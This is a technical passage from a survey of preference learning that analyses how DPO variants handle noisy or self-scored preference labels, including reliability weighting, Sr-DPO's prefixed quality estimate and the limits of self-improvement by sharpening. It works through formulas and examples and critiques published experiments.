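A method can estimate how reliable a pair's label is instead of simply keeping or dropping the pair. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, first work out which weights would restore the ideal margin. If people prefer response A to B with probability $\eta$, that margin is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, or 2.20 when $\eta = 0.9$. If 20% of labels are flipped, A wins only 74% of the time in the data, and DPO's target margin falls to 1.05. To restore 2.20, labels that favour A need about 3.2 times the weight of labels that favour B.

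Nobody knows $\eta$ in practice, so a small network learns to set the weights. Its inputs are the margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network assigns a weight to every pair in the batch, and the policy takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
2. The trial policy compares two responses to a prompt, and then compares them again after translation of the prompt into Chinese and back.
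3. If the first comparison is at least 60% confident, it serves as a constant label for the second.
4. The network adjusts its weights to make the two comparisons agree more closely, and the policy takes its real step with the new weights.

Qu, Li and Yuan trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with randomly flipped labels. GPT-5.1 compared the results with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts, with ties allowed:

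| Task and share flipped | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO | Average weight, unflipped pairs | Average weight, flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 62% | 14% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 61% | 9% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 61% | 12% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 65% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 74% | 13% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 41% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

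The network mostly gave flipped pairs less weight, although it had no labels showing which pairs were flipped. In dialogue with 40% flipped labels, the weights barely differed between flipped and unflipped pairs, yet the policy still beat DPO. Some of the benefit may therefore come from smaller updates, since a weight of about 0.5 on every pair acts much like a lower learning rate. IPO's squared loss did badly in these tests. On summaries with 30% flipped labels, it won 13% of comparisons with DPO and lost 41%.

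A much simpler weight, the policy's own confidence $\sigma(m)$, came close to the learned weights in most settings. The learned weights were clearly better in two of the six, with win rates of 61% against 49% on summaries with 40% of labels flipped, and 74% against 64% on dialogue with 30% flipped. The formula for the simple weight implies that, averaged over many labels for similar pairs, its push on the policy is proportional to the difference between the shares of labels for and against. This push never reaches a balance, so if 60% of labels favour A, the policy moves towards A without limit. The consistency test also has a weakness, since a policy that is wrong in the same way before and after translation passes it.

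Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, allow a label to be reversed as well as ignored. They give each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the observed label as

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

When the reliability $w$ is 1, this loss is the same as DPO's. When $w = \tfrac12$, the pair has no effect, and when $w = 0$, its label is reversed. For example, DPO gives a pair with a margin of −2 a gradient weight of 0.88. That weight falls to 0.23 at $w = 0.8$ and to −0.12 at $w = 0$.

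Training alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy, holding the other fixed each time. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. In the language-model experiment, the cut-off was 0.85 standard deviations below zero. The worked pair, with its margin of 0.4, would therefore keep its full weight even if its label were wrong.

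Luo and colleagues compared this with PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, which also uses the margin to decide how far to follow, reverse or neutralise each label. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and a reward model compared the responses with those of a model trained by plain DPO on unflipped labels. The soft labels and the debiased loss used the true share of flips:

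| Win rate with this share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Soft labels | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Debiased loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods that use the margin held up very well, but probably not because they found the wrong labels. Reliability weighting flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well, though its corrections picked out flipped pairs no more often than chance. (Cho and colleagues' own test gave a more favourable result, with a flipped pair looking more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.) Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. This may be because UltraFeedback has some errors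 of its own, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that it helps to reduce the influence of pairs the policy has trouble fitting, whether or not their labels are wrong.

The margin becomes informative only after some training, so PLC-DPO starts with plain DPO and then applies only confident corrections. Without these two precautions, its average win rate against DPO in one set of tests fell from 59.0% to 48.9%. PLC-DPO also compares each margin with the running average. If the average is 0.8, the worked pair counts as evidence of a flipped label, even though the policy ranks the two responses in the same order as the label.

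### Hard pair or wrong label

One label is often not enough to tell whether a pair is hard or mislabelled. Luo and colleagues prove that when flipped and correct labels are equally common, even the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, where $m$ is the true margin and is known. The error rate is 40% for a margin of 0.4, compared with 50% for guessing, and falls to 5% for a margin of 3. Dropping close pairs or imitating their chosen responses is therefore safer than reversing their labels.

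For clearly negative margins, the answer depends on how common wrong labels are. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random and the policy's margins are well calibrated, Bayes' rule makes a label more likely wrong than right when

$$m < -\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The threshold is −1.39 when 20% of the labels are wrong and −2.94 when 5% are. If an overconfident policy's margins are twice as large as they should be, both thresholds double. A margin of −2 can therefore indicate a wrong label in a noisy dataset but a hard pair in a clean one. The margin should also come from a model that has not trained on the pair, as in Gao and colleagues' method, because training pulls the margin towards the label.

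Self-scored labels are harder to correct by reweighting. The reweighting experiments flipped labels at random, so the errors were unrelated to the policy's beliefs. When the policy labels its own pairs, a mistaken belief such as the story about the sea affects both the label and the margin. Reliability weighting would leave such a pair at full weight, and an offset computed from the same score would increase the pair's effect on training. An oracle check therefore has to include pairs where the score and the margin agree, since these will include the policy's most confident mistakes.

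## Refining the DPO loss with the model's own estimate

A policy's mistaken beliefs should do less damage if something else decides which response is better and the policy only estimates by how much. Quality-Aware Self-Refinement, the method of Yu and colleagues, works this way. It keeps every label in an existing dataset of preference pairs, such as one labelled by people. As DPO trains the policy on these pairs, the policy also estimates the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair, and this estimate sets the pair's offset.

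Yu et al., like Amini et al., object that DPO treats all pairs alike, even when the chosen response is barely better than the rejected one. But Amini et al.'s offset needs a score for every response, and Yu et al. want to get the same information from the policy alone.

### Why the ordinary margin is no use

The policy already gives each pair a margin $m$, so the obvious choice is to use that as the estimate. But subtracting a fraction $\lambda$ of the margin from the margin itself gives

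$$-\log\sigma(m-\lambda m) = -\log\sigma\big((1-\lambda)\,m\big)$$

Since $m$ is $\beta$ times a difference in log-ratios, this is the DPO loss with $(1-\lambda)\beta$ in place of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, it is plain DPO at $\beta = 0.05$, so the policy's own estimate adds no information.

The result is nearly the same if the software treats the offset as a constant during differentiation, as in the final method. The gradient then points in the same direction as with $\beta = 0.05$ but is twice as large. The difference in size has little effect here because RMSprop, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. At $\lambda = 1$, however, the gradient weight would stay at 0.5 no matter how wide the margin became, much like in Rafailov and colleagues' failed run without the weight.

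### A second margin, with a prefix

Yu and colleagues therefore compute the margin a second time, with a fixed instruction $p$ in front of the prompt. The instruction asks for "a response with a usefulness rating of 100 out of 100" and adds that the response should be harmless. Neither model writes anything new. Both compute the probabilities of the two existing responses after the longer prompt, and the estimate, which Yu and colleagues call the refinement function, is

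$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid p,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid p,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid p,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid p,x)}$$

Here is an example with made-up log-probabilities for the two answers about the sky and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Prompt | Answer | Reference model | Policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Scattering (chosen) | −42 | −37 | 0.5 |
| Plain | Sea (rejected) | −40 | −45 | −0.5 |
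| With prefix | Scattering (chosen) | −41 | −33 | 0.8 |
| With prefix | Sea (rejected) | −41 | −48 | −0.7 |

The ordinary margin is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and $\Delta$ is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

The hope is that asking for an excellent response makes the policy a better judge of one. But the reference model sees the prefix too, and this removes much of what the prefix might reveal. Write $e$ for the amount by which the prefix shifts a model's log-probabilities in favour of the chosen response. Rearranging the formula gives

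$$\Delta = m + \beta\,(e_\pi - e_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the example, the reference model goes from preferring the sea answer by 2 to having no preference, so $e_{\mathrm{ref}} = 2$. The policy's preference for the scattering answer goes from 8 to 15, so $e_\pi = 7$. Only the difference between these shifts counts, so $\Delta$ = 1.0 + 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 1.5. The reference model's shift of 2 reflects the model's knowledge of useful answers from before preference training, and it is subtracted out. DLMA keeps this kind of knowledge because it compares one model under two different prompts.

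At the first training step, the policy is a copy of the reference model. Every ratio in the formula is then 1, with or without the prefix, so $\Delta$ is 0 for every pair and the first update is identical to DPO's. This is true even if the model already knows which answer is more useful. Later, $\Delta$ reflects only what preference training has changed, including what the policy has learned from the labels of the pairs it is used to assess.

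### The two losses

Self-refined DPO, or Sr-DPO, uses this estimate as the offset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sr-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda\,\mathrm{sg}[\Delta]\big)$$

The symbol sg stands for the stop-gradient, which holds $\Delta$ constant during differentiation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs.
2. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model with the plain prompt, which gives $m$.
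3. Compute them again with the prefix, which gives $\Delta$.
4. Update the policy on the loss above. The next step uses the new policy for both $m$ and $\Delta$.

The table shows the effect on a pair with a margin of 1.0 when $\lambda = 0.5$. Its last column gives the $\beta$ at which plain DPO would have the same loss for this pair.

| Estimate $\Delta$ | $m - \lambda\Delta$ | Loss | Gradient weight | Equivalent $\beta$ |
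|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.341 | 0.289 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 (same as the margin) | 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.576 | 0.438 | 0.025 |

Any positive $\Delta$ makes the weight higher than it would be in DPO. If the policy favours the rejected response, the weight is lower than in DPO. For example, with $m$ and $\Delta$ both at −0.4, it falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The method therefore gives more weight than DPO does to pairs the policy has already learned and less to those it still gets wrong.

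The last column shows that Sr-DPO in effect uses a separate $\beta$ for each pair. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists β-DPO, which varies $\beta$ explicitly instead of adding an offset.

One can also read Sr-DPO as DPO with a moving reference model. Using the following distribution as the reference in plain DPO gives exactly $m - \lambda\Delta$:

$$\pi'_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid p,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid p,x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

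As the policy changes, this reference moves part of the way with it, so the policy can drift further from its starting point before the loss holds it back. This fits *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, where Yang and colleagues describe DPO as a ranking loss whose target is the reference model's own preference between the two responses. A reference that prefers the chosen response more strongly sets a higher target.

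The second method, Sr-IPO, adds the estimate to the target of IPO's squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sr-IPO}} = \left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sg}[\Delta]\right)^2$$

The log-ratio gap $m/\beta$ in the example is 10, and IPO's target is 5. The target rises to 5.75 with $\Delta = 1.5$ and to 5.1 with $\Delta = 0.2$. These increases are small, apparently because the derivation drops a factor of $1/\beta$. Yu and colleagues start from an objective that adds $\lambda$ times the prefixed reward to IPO's, and solving it gives a target of $1/(2\beta) + \lambda\Delta/\beta$. That target would be 12.5 with $\Delta = 1.5$ and 6 with $\Delta = 0.2$. With a target of 12.5, training would widen the example's gap instead of narrowing it. A larger $\lambda$ could make up for the missing factor, but the largest value in the experiments was 1.

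### What the argument assumes

Yu and colleagues want $\Delta$ to be larger when the true difference in quality is larger. They prove that it is, assuming that the policy's implicit reward ranks every pair correctly and that adding the prefix does not change which response is better.

The first assumption can't hold at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are zero. Later on, it amounts to assuming that DPO has succeeded, in which case the policy would already rank every pair correctly and the labels would be of little use.

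Real models fall well short of this, although the best-known evidence is indirect. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether preference-trained models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. The DPO-trained Zephyr-7B did so on 42% of pairs in one dataset, or 54% after adjusting for length, when perfect training would typically have produced 98% or 99%. But these figures are based on the probabilities themselves, and an implicit reward can rank a pair correctly even when the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response. DICE's comparison is closer to what the assumption requires, and its implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on about 70% of pairs.

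Even if both assumptions held, the proof would cover only a narrow case. It would show that, for two pairs of responses to the same prompt, a pair with both the better chosen response and the worse rejected response has the larger $\Delta$. For example, if four responses have true qualities of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the pair (5, 1) would have a larger $\Delta$ than (4, 2). The proof would not establish whether (5, 4) or (4, 2) has the larger $\Delta$, because (5, 4) has a better chosen response but also a better rejected one.

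The method, however, is meant to tell strong pairs from weak ones across a whole dataset, where the prompts differ. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt. In such a dataset, the proof does not apply to any two training pairs.

The proof would be hard to extend, because the assumptions concern only the order of responses, not the size of the differences. A policy could rank every pair correctly and still assign a gap of 2 to a trivial difference on one prompt and a gap of 0.1 to a huge one on another. Length is one likely source of such errors, because $\Delta$ sums over tokens, as the implicit reward does in DICE, where the uncorrected score strongly favoured long responses. A pair may therefore get a large offset just because its chosen response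 is long.

To support the second assumption, Yu and colleagues report that the implicit rewards rank pairs about as accurately with the prefix as without it. This is some reassurance, but it could also mean that the prefix changes very little. If $\Delta$ were almost equal to $m$, the method would reduce to the rescaling of $\beta$ that the prefix was meant to avoid. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether the two are almost equal, since margins can agree on the order and differ in size. A plot of $\Delta$ against $m$ would show this, but the paper doesn't include one.

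### The experiments

The first experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small pretrained model. After fine-tuning it on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Yu and colleagues trained it on the pairs with each method. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which has two-turn conversations, and on Vicuna-Bench, which has 80 single questions:

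| | MT-Bench: win / tie / lose | Vicuna-Bench: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sr-DPO against DPO | 45.6% / 33.8% / 20.6% | 63.8% / 13.8% / 22.5% |
| Sr-IPO against IPO | 38.8% / 25.0% / 26.3% | 60.0% / 8.8% / 31.3% |
| Sr-DPO against IPO | 42.5% / 21.3% / 36.3% | 66.3% / 11.5% / 26.3% |
| Sr-IPO against DPO | 38.6% / 28.9% / 32.5% | 61.3% / 5.0% / 33.8% |

Sr-DPO's lead over DPO, which is 51 wins to 18 losses on Vicuna-Bench, is too large to be luck in the choice of questions. In two of the eight results, the win, tie and loss rates don't add up to 100%. For Sr-IPO against IPO on MT-Bench they add up to 90%, so Sr-IPO's 12.5-point lead could be anything from 2.5 to 22.5 points, depending on which rates the missing 10% belongs to. For Sr-DPO against IPO on Vicuna-Bench they add up to 104%. The tie rate, printed as 11.5%, is probably a misprint, since 11.5% of 80 questions is not a whole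 number and 7.5% would make the total 100%.

GPT-4's judgements are also less reliable here than the size of the leads suggests. The paper prints four of them, and the longer answer wins in three. One task was to write an email apologising to a customer and reassuring them that the problem with their order had been resolved. DPO's email does this. Sr-DPO's email says that the company is still processing the order, yet GPT-4 prefers it, partly for a mention of "fulfillment partners" that the email doesn't contain. In another comparison, both answers give the number of lightning strikes on Earth as 2,500 a day, when the real number is in the millions, and GPT-4 prefers the longer one. Sr-DPO's answer is also shown first in all four, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the comparisons in the opposite order.

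The second set of experiments doesn't depend on a judge. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and tested it on six standard benchmarks:

| | Before | DPO | Sr-DPO | IPO | Sr-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 60.41 | 63.05 | 65.27 | 61.86 | 62.46 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 59.30 | 60.30 | 46.03 | 47.87 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 74.19 | 78.53 | 80.82 | 79.24 | 79.32 |
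| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 31.01 | 33.36 | 35.91 | 39.80 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.85 | 84.89 | 85.52 | 82.80 | 83.15 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.92 | 61.44 | 61.63 | 61.55 | 61.80 |
| Average | 58.14 | 63.04 | 64.48 | 61.23 | 62.40 |

Both refined methods beat their unrefined counterparts on all six benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance. But their average scores are only 1.4 and 1.2 points higher, and the paper reports no margins of error or repeated runs. With more training pairs, DPO and IPO got worse on four of the six benchmarks, while the refined methods mostly kept improving. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the refined methods overfit less.

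They also tested whether the margins after training reflected differences in quality. On 200 UltraFeedback pairs, the correlation between the log-ratio gap and the difference in GPT-4's ratings was 0.21 for DPO and 0.26 for Sr-DPO. For IPO and Sr-IPO it was 0.11 and 0.13. With 200 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so these differences are weak evidence. Even the highest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only 7% of the variation in the rating differences. More importantly, this test examines the margin after training, not $\Delta$ itself. They never checked directly whether $\Delta$ is larger for pairs that GPT-4 or people consider further apart.

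The refinement adds a modest amount of compute, raising training time on HH-RLHF from 16.8 to 20.8 GPU hours, or about 24%. The extra passes with the prefix need no gradients, and because the reference model never changes, one could run its half of them once and store the results.

### Missing controls

The experiments show that the refined models did better, but not whether the estimate of quality was the reason. The doubts below are inferences from the formulas and the published numbers, and nobody seems to have tested them.

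The most important missing comparison is DPO with a smaller $\beta$. Every run used $\beta = 0.1$, while Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 using the first 50 pairs of the HH-RLHF test set. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the bigger problem is that the baselines had no setting to tune. Qu and colleagues note in their LSC-DPO work that the DPO loss depends on the log-ratio gap only through its product with $\beta$. So to the extent that $\Delta$ follows the ordinary margin, tuning $\lambda$ indirectly tunes $\beta$. When Yu and colleagues varied $\lambda$, win rates first rose and then fell, which is also what one would expect from lowering $\beta$ past its best value.

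There is good reason to think 0.1 was not the best value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the right $\beta$ depends on the model and the data. An answer to eengad's question on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives 0.01 as the setting in the original recipe for training Zephyr-7B with DPO. That is a tenth of the value Yu and colleagues used in their baseline for a closely related model. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a set of published runs from the same family of recipes, covers DPO and IPO in several configurations on a Zephyr model and UltraFeedback, so Yu and colleagues could have produced a fairer baseline without much difficulty.

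The results for Sr-IPO raise a different doubt. If the prefix made no difference, the feedback from $\Delta$ at $\lambda = 0.5$ would move IPO's final log-ratio gap only from 5 to about 5.3, yet GSM8K accuracy rose by almost four points. Either $\Delta$ was many times larger than the ordinary margin, or small changes to the training affect these benchmarks more than the tables suggest. Repeating each run with a few random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

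Yu and colleagues explain that a large $\Delta$ pushes training to widen the gap between the two responses. That is hard to reconcile with their results on the HH-RLHF training pairs, where Sr-DPO and Sr-IPO had smaller average gaps than DPO and IPO, with similar accuracy. They present the smaller gaps as a benefit because the method "avoid[s] always enlarging" the difference.

The smaller-$\beta$ explanation doesn't easily account for the shrinking gaps either. The ideal margin depends only on the share of people who prefer the chosen response, so by Chen, Malladi and colleagues' formula, the ideal log-ratio gap is inversely proportional to $\beta$. If 80% prefer that response, the ideal gap is 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 27.7 at $\beta = 0.05$, so a smaller $\beta$ should also widen the gap. Yu and colleagues normalise their gradients, so higher weights need not produce larger updates, but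 this doesn't explain why the gaps would shrink. Perhaps the training software recorded the margin after subtracting the offset, although the paper defines the plotted quantity without it.

Two further runs would help isolate the effect of the prefix. The first would give every pair the average offset, a control that self-scored offsets need in general. The second would replace the prefix with a neutral instruction of the same length. If both runs did as well as Sr-DPO, the prefix's request for a perfect response would have added nothing.

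### Replications and related methods

Yu and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024 and have not revised it since. No one seems to have published a replication or a later direct comparison of Sr-DPO with its competitors, but several later papers are relevant to parts of the method.

Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, measured how a fixed request for quality changes a model's probabilities. With the pretrained Llama-3-8B, adding "please generate a better response" lowered the average loss on a preference dataset from 2.283 to 2.262. Asking for "another" response lowered it to 2.275, and asking for a "worse" one left it almost unchanged at 2.284. The model responds to the meaning of the request, but only slightly. This small effect doesn't rule out a useful $\Delta$, because small differences can add up over hundreds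 of tokens, but it suggests testing more than one wording of the prefix.

Ma, Tian and colleagues use the instruction differently. After ordinary DPO, they train the model again on the same pairs, with the other response and the request for a better one in the context. The model learns to produce the chosen response when given the rejected one, and to avoid producing the rejected response when given the chosen one. For Pythia 2.8B, this raised the win rate against the datasets' chosen responses by an average of 3.3 points over four datasets, but by only 0.9 on HH-RLHF. Some of the gain may come from the additional round of training. Still, the model processes the two responses together and can compare them directly, which Sr-DPO's separate passes do not allow.

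The closest relative of Sr-DPO is AlphaDPO. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, use the ordinary margin as the offset, which is the very choice that Yu and colleagues ruled out. It works here because the quantity it is subtracted from is different:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - \mathrm{sg}[\gamma + \alpha M^*]\big), \qquad u = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

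The score $u$ comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token. $M^*$ is the DPO margin rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset, $\gamma$ is a constant offset, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the margin. Since $u$ omits the reference model and treats length differently from $M^*$, subtracting $M^*$ does more than change $\beta$.

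The rescaling also provides one of the controls missing from Yu and colleagues' work. A pair with an average margin gets the offset $\gamma$, and raising the offset for some pairs lowers it for others, so any benefit over SimPO can't come from a higher average offset. Wu and colleagues report that AlphaDPO beat both DPO and SimPO with three families of models, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval. Their theoretical justification is less convincing because it derives $\gamma$ from a uniform distribution over text, under which two responses of equal length are equally probable and $\gamma$ would be zero. The experiments are still the best evidence that a policy's own margin can be a useful offset.

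Other methods get the size of the difference from outside the policy. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a separate reward model. Khorasani and colleagues use people's ratings of how strongly they prefer one response, and a small network that learns how sharply the loss should react on each prompt. To fit this network, they take each pair's margin from a model that did not train on that prompt. Gao and colleagues take a similar precaution, and Sr-DPO could too. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Khorasani and colleagues' method that also corrects for length had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO.

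Human ratings can also provide information that $\Delta$ cannot. Suppose people say that A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and A beats C by 3. No set of scores for the individual responses fits all three ratings, because the first two imply that A beats C by 6. Khorasani and colleagues prove that such mismatches are what make it possible to separate the differences in reward from the noise in judgements about a prompt. $\Delta$ can never produce such a mismatch, because it is always the difference between two scores, one for each response.

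*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) most directly collects the information Yu and colleagues wanted, by asking which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. These labels could test whether $\Delta$ ranks pairs correctly across prompts. In an unexpected trade-off, one way of choosing which pairs to compare made the trained model better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. Choosing pairs at random improved the model's writing over DPO with fixed or score-based offsets. A more accurate $\Delta$ would therefore not guarantee a better policy.

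## What self-scored training can add and why gains stop

A policy that trains only on its own responses and scores receives no new facts about the world. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, reworking a model's output cannot add information that the model did not already have. Yet several of the methods described so far improved their models, sometimes by nearly as much as training on correct answers did. The improvement must come from better use of what the model already knows, so that knowledge limits how large the improvement can be.

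### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training overcomes a shortage of computation, not of information. A language model can quickly compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is much harder because the number of possible responses is enormous. Huang and colleagues show that this is NP-hard in the worst case (no known method is fast on every instance).

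Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, can miss the most probable response. Suppose an answer begins with "The" with probability 0.6 and "Air" with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "Air". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a response with probability 0.18, but the best response starting with "Air" has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response only if that response has a probability above one half.

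Sharpening is training that moves probability towards the responses with the highest self-scores. The model can then write in one attempt a response it could previously have found only by sampling many and choosing among them. Formally, a sharpened model gives the top-scoring response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, regardless of that response's quality.

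The theory takes the starting model's log-probability as the self-score. With this score, the best policy for the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. If a model assigns 48% to the sea answer, 32% to the scattering answer and 20% to a third answer, the sea answer rises to 62% and the scattering answer falls to 27%. A second round, starting from the new model, moves them to 81% and 16%. The order of the answers never changes, so sharpening helps only where the model's most probable answer is already a good one.

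The model must also generate its highest-scoring response often enough for training to find it. A response with a 5% probability has a 56% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and one with a 1% probability has a 15% chance. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the average of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the highest-scoring response.

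To test whether more probable responses are better, researchers drew 50 responses per prompt from several models of the time and kept the most probable one. It was more accurate than a single random response for every combination of model and task, but more accurate than greedy decoding only for some. Taking more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak or because the most probable responses were too short to include proper reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the selected responses raised its accuracy 19% above that of greedy decoding on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

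### The gap between generating and verifying

Whether sharpening will help depends on how well the self-score separates good responses from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is the rise in average quality from filtering or reweighting a model's responses by its own scores:

$$\mathrm{gap} = J(\pi_{\mathrm{filtered}}) - J(\pi)$$

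Here $J$ is average quality, such as the share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its own check accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are correct 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18) = 64% of the time, so the gap is 24 points. If the check accepted both kinds equally often, the gap would be zero. Training on the accepted answers should improve the model by at least the gap minus any error in learning to imitate them.

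Measuring the gap before training keeps other effects out of the result. In one experiment, accuracy rose by more than the gap after training, and Song and colleagues attributed the extra gain to the model learning the required answer format.

Self-scoring helps only if the model can check answers, which is often easier than producing them. Song and colleagues gave 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles to Qwen2 models of four sizes. Filtering answers by the model's own verdicts raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The three smaller models gained nothing, although verifying a completed grid only requires comparing its rows, columns and boxes. Filtering also failed to improve Llama-2 7B's accuracy on school and competition mathematics with nearly every way of asking for a verdict.

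The gap was also close to zero on trivia questions, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, tested them throughout training, and found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. The models also kept the ability to verify for longer when training moved on to other material. Self-scoring could therefore recover some facts that a model can no longer reliably state.

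The same pattern appears in a much stronger model. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When they showed it a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose it judges one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, and the two verdicts are independent. It would accept only the correct score 70% of the time, only the incorrect score 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Preference pairs built from the cases where it accepts only one score would have the right label 97% of the time.

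The incorrect scores in this test, however, were altered versions of the real ones, not the model's own mistakes. Models are probably worse at rejecting their own mistakes, which may partly explain why this result differs from Song and colleagues'. Davidson and colleagues also found that after training replaced an old fact with a new one, models stated the new one but still accepted both. A self-score might therefore fail to penalise an outdated answer.

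Training on filtered answers shrinks the gap. In the worked example, if the check always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every answer that passed the first filter will also pass the second. The model is then 64% accurate, its check accepts everything it writes, and the gap is zero. In practice, verdicts vary, so the gap can take longer to close. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, and the gap was almost gone after two or three rounds at every size.

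Over the rounds, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The models had become more reliable on questions they could usually answer, but had lost some correct answers that they used to write only rarely.

Better answers don't automatically bring the better checking needed to reopen the gap between the two. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems does not naturally make it better at verifying its own solutions, even on the same task, but that training it only to verify does make it better at solving problems.

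### What a majority vote does to the probabilities

For majority votes, it is possible to work out where repeated training leads. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by He, Zuo and colleagues, starts from the optimum of the penalised objective. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) As in the derivation of DPO, this optimum scales each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, here with the current policy as the reference model. Only responses that end in the majority answer earn a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales. If the majority answer has a total probability of $p$, its new probability is

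$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

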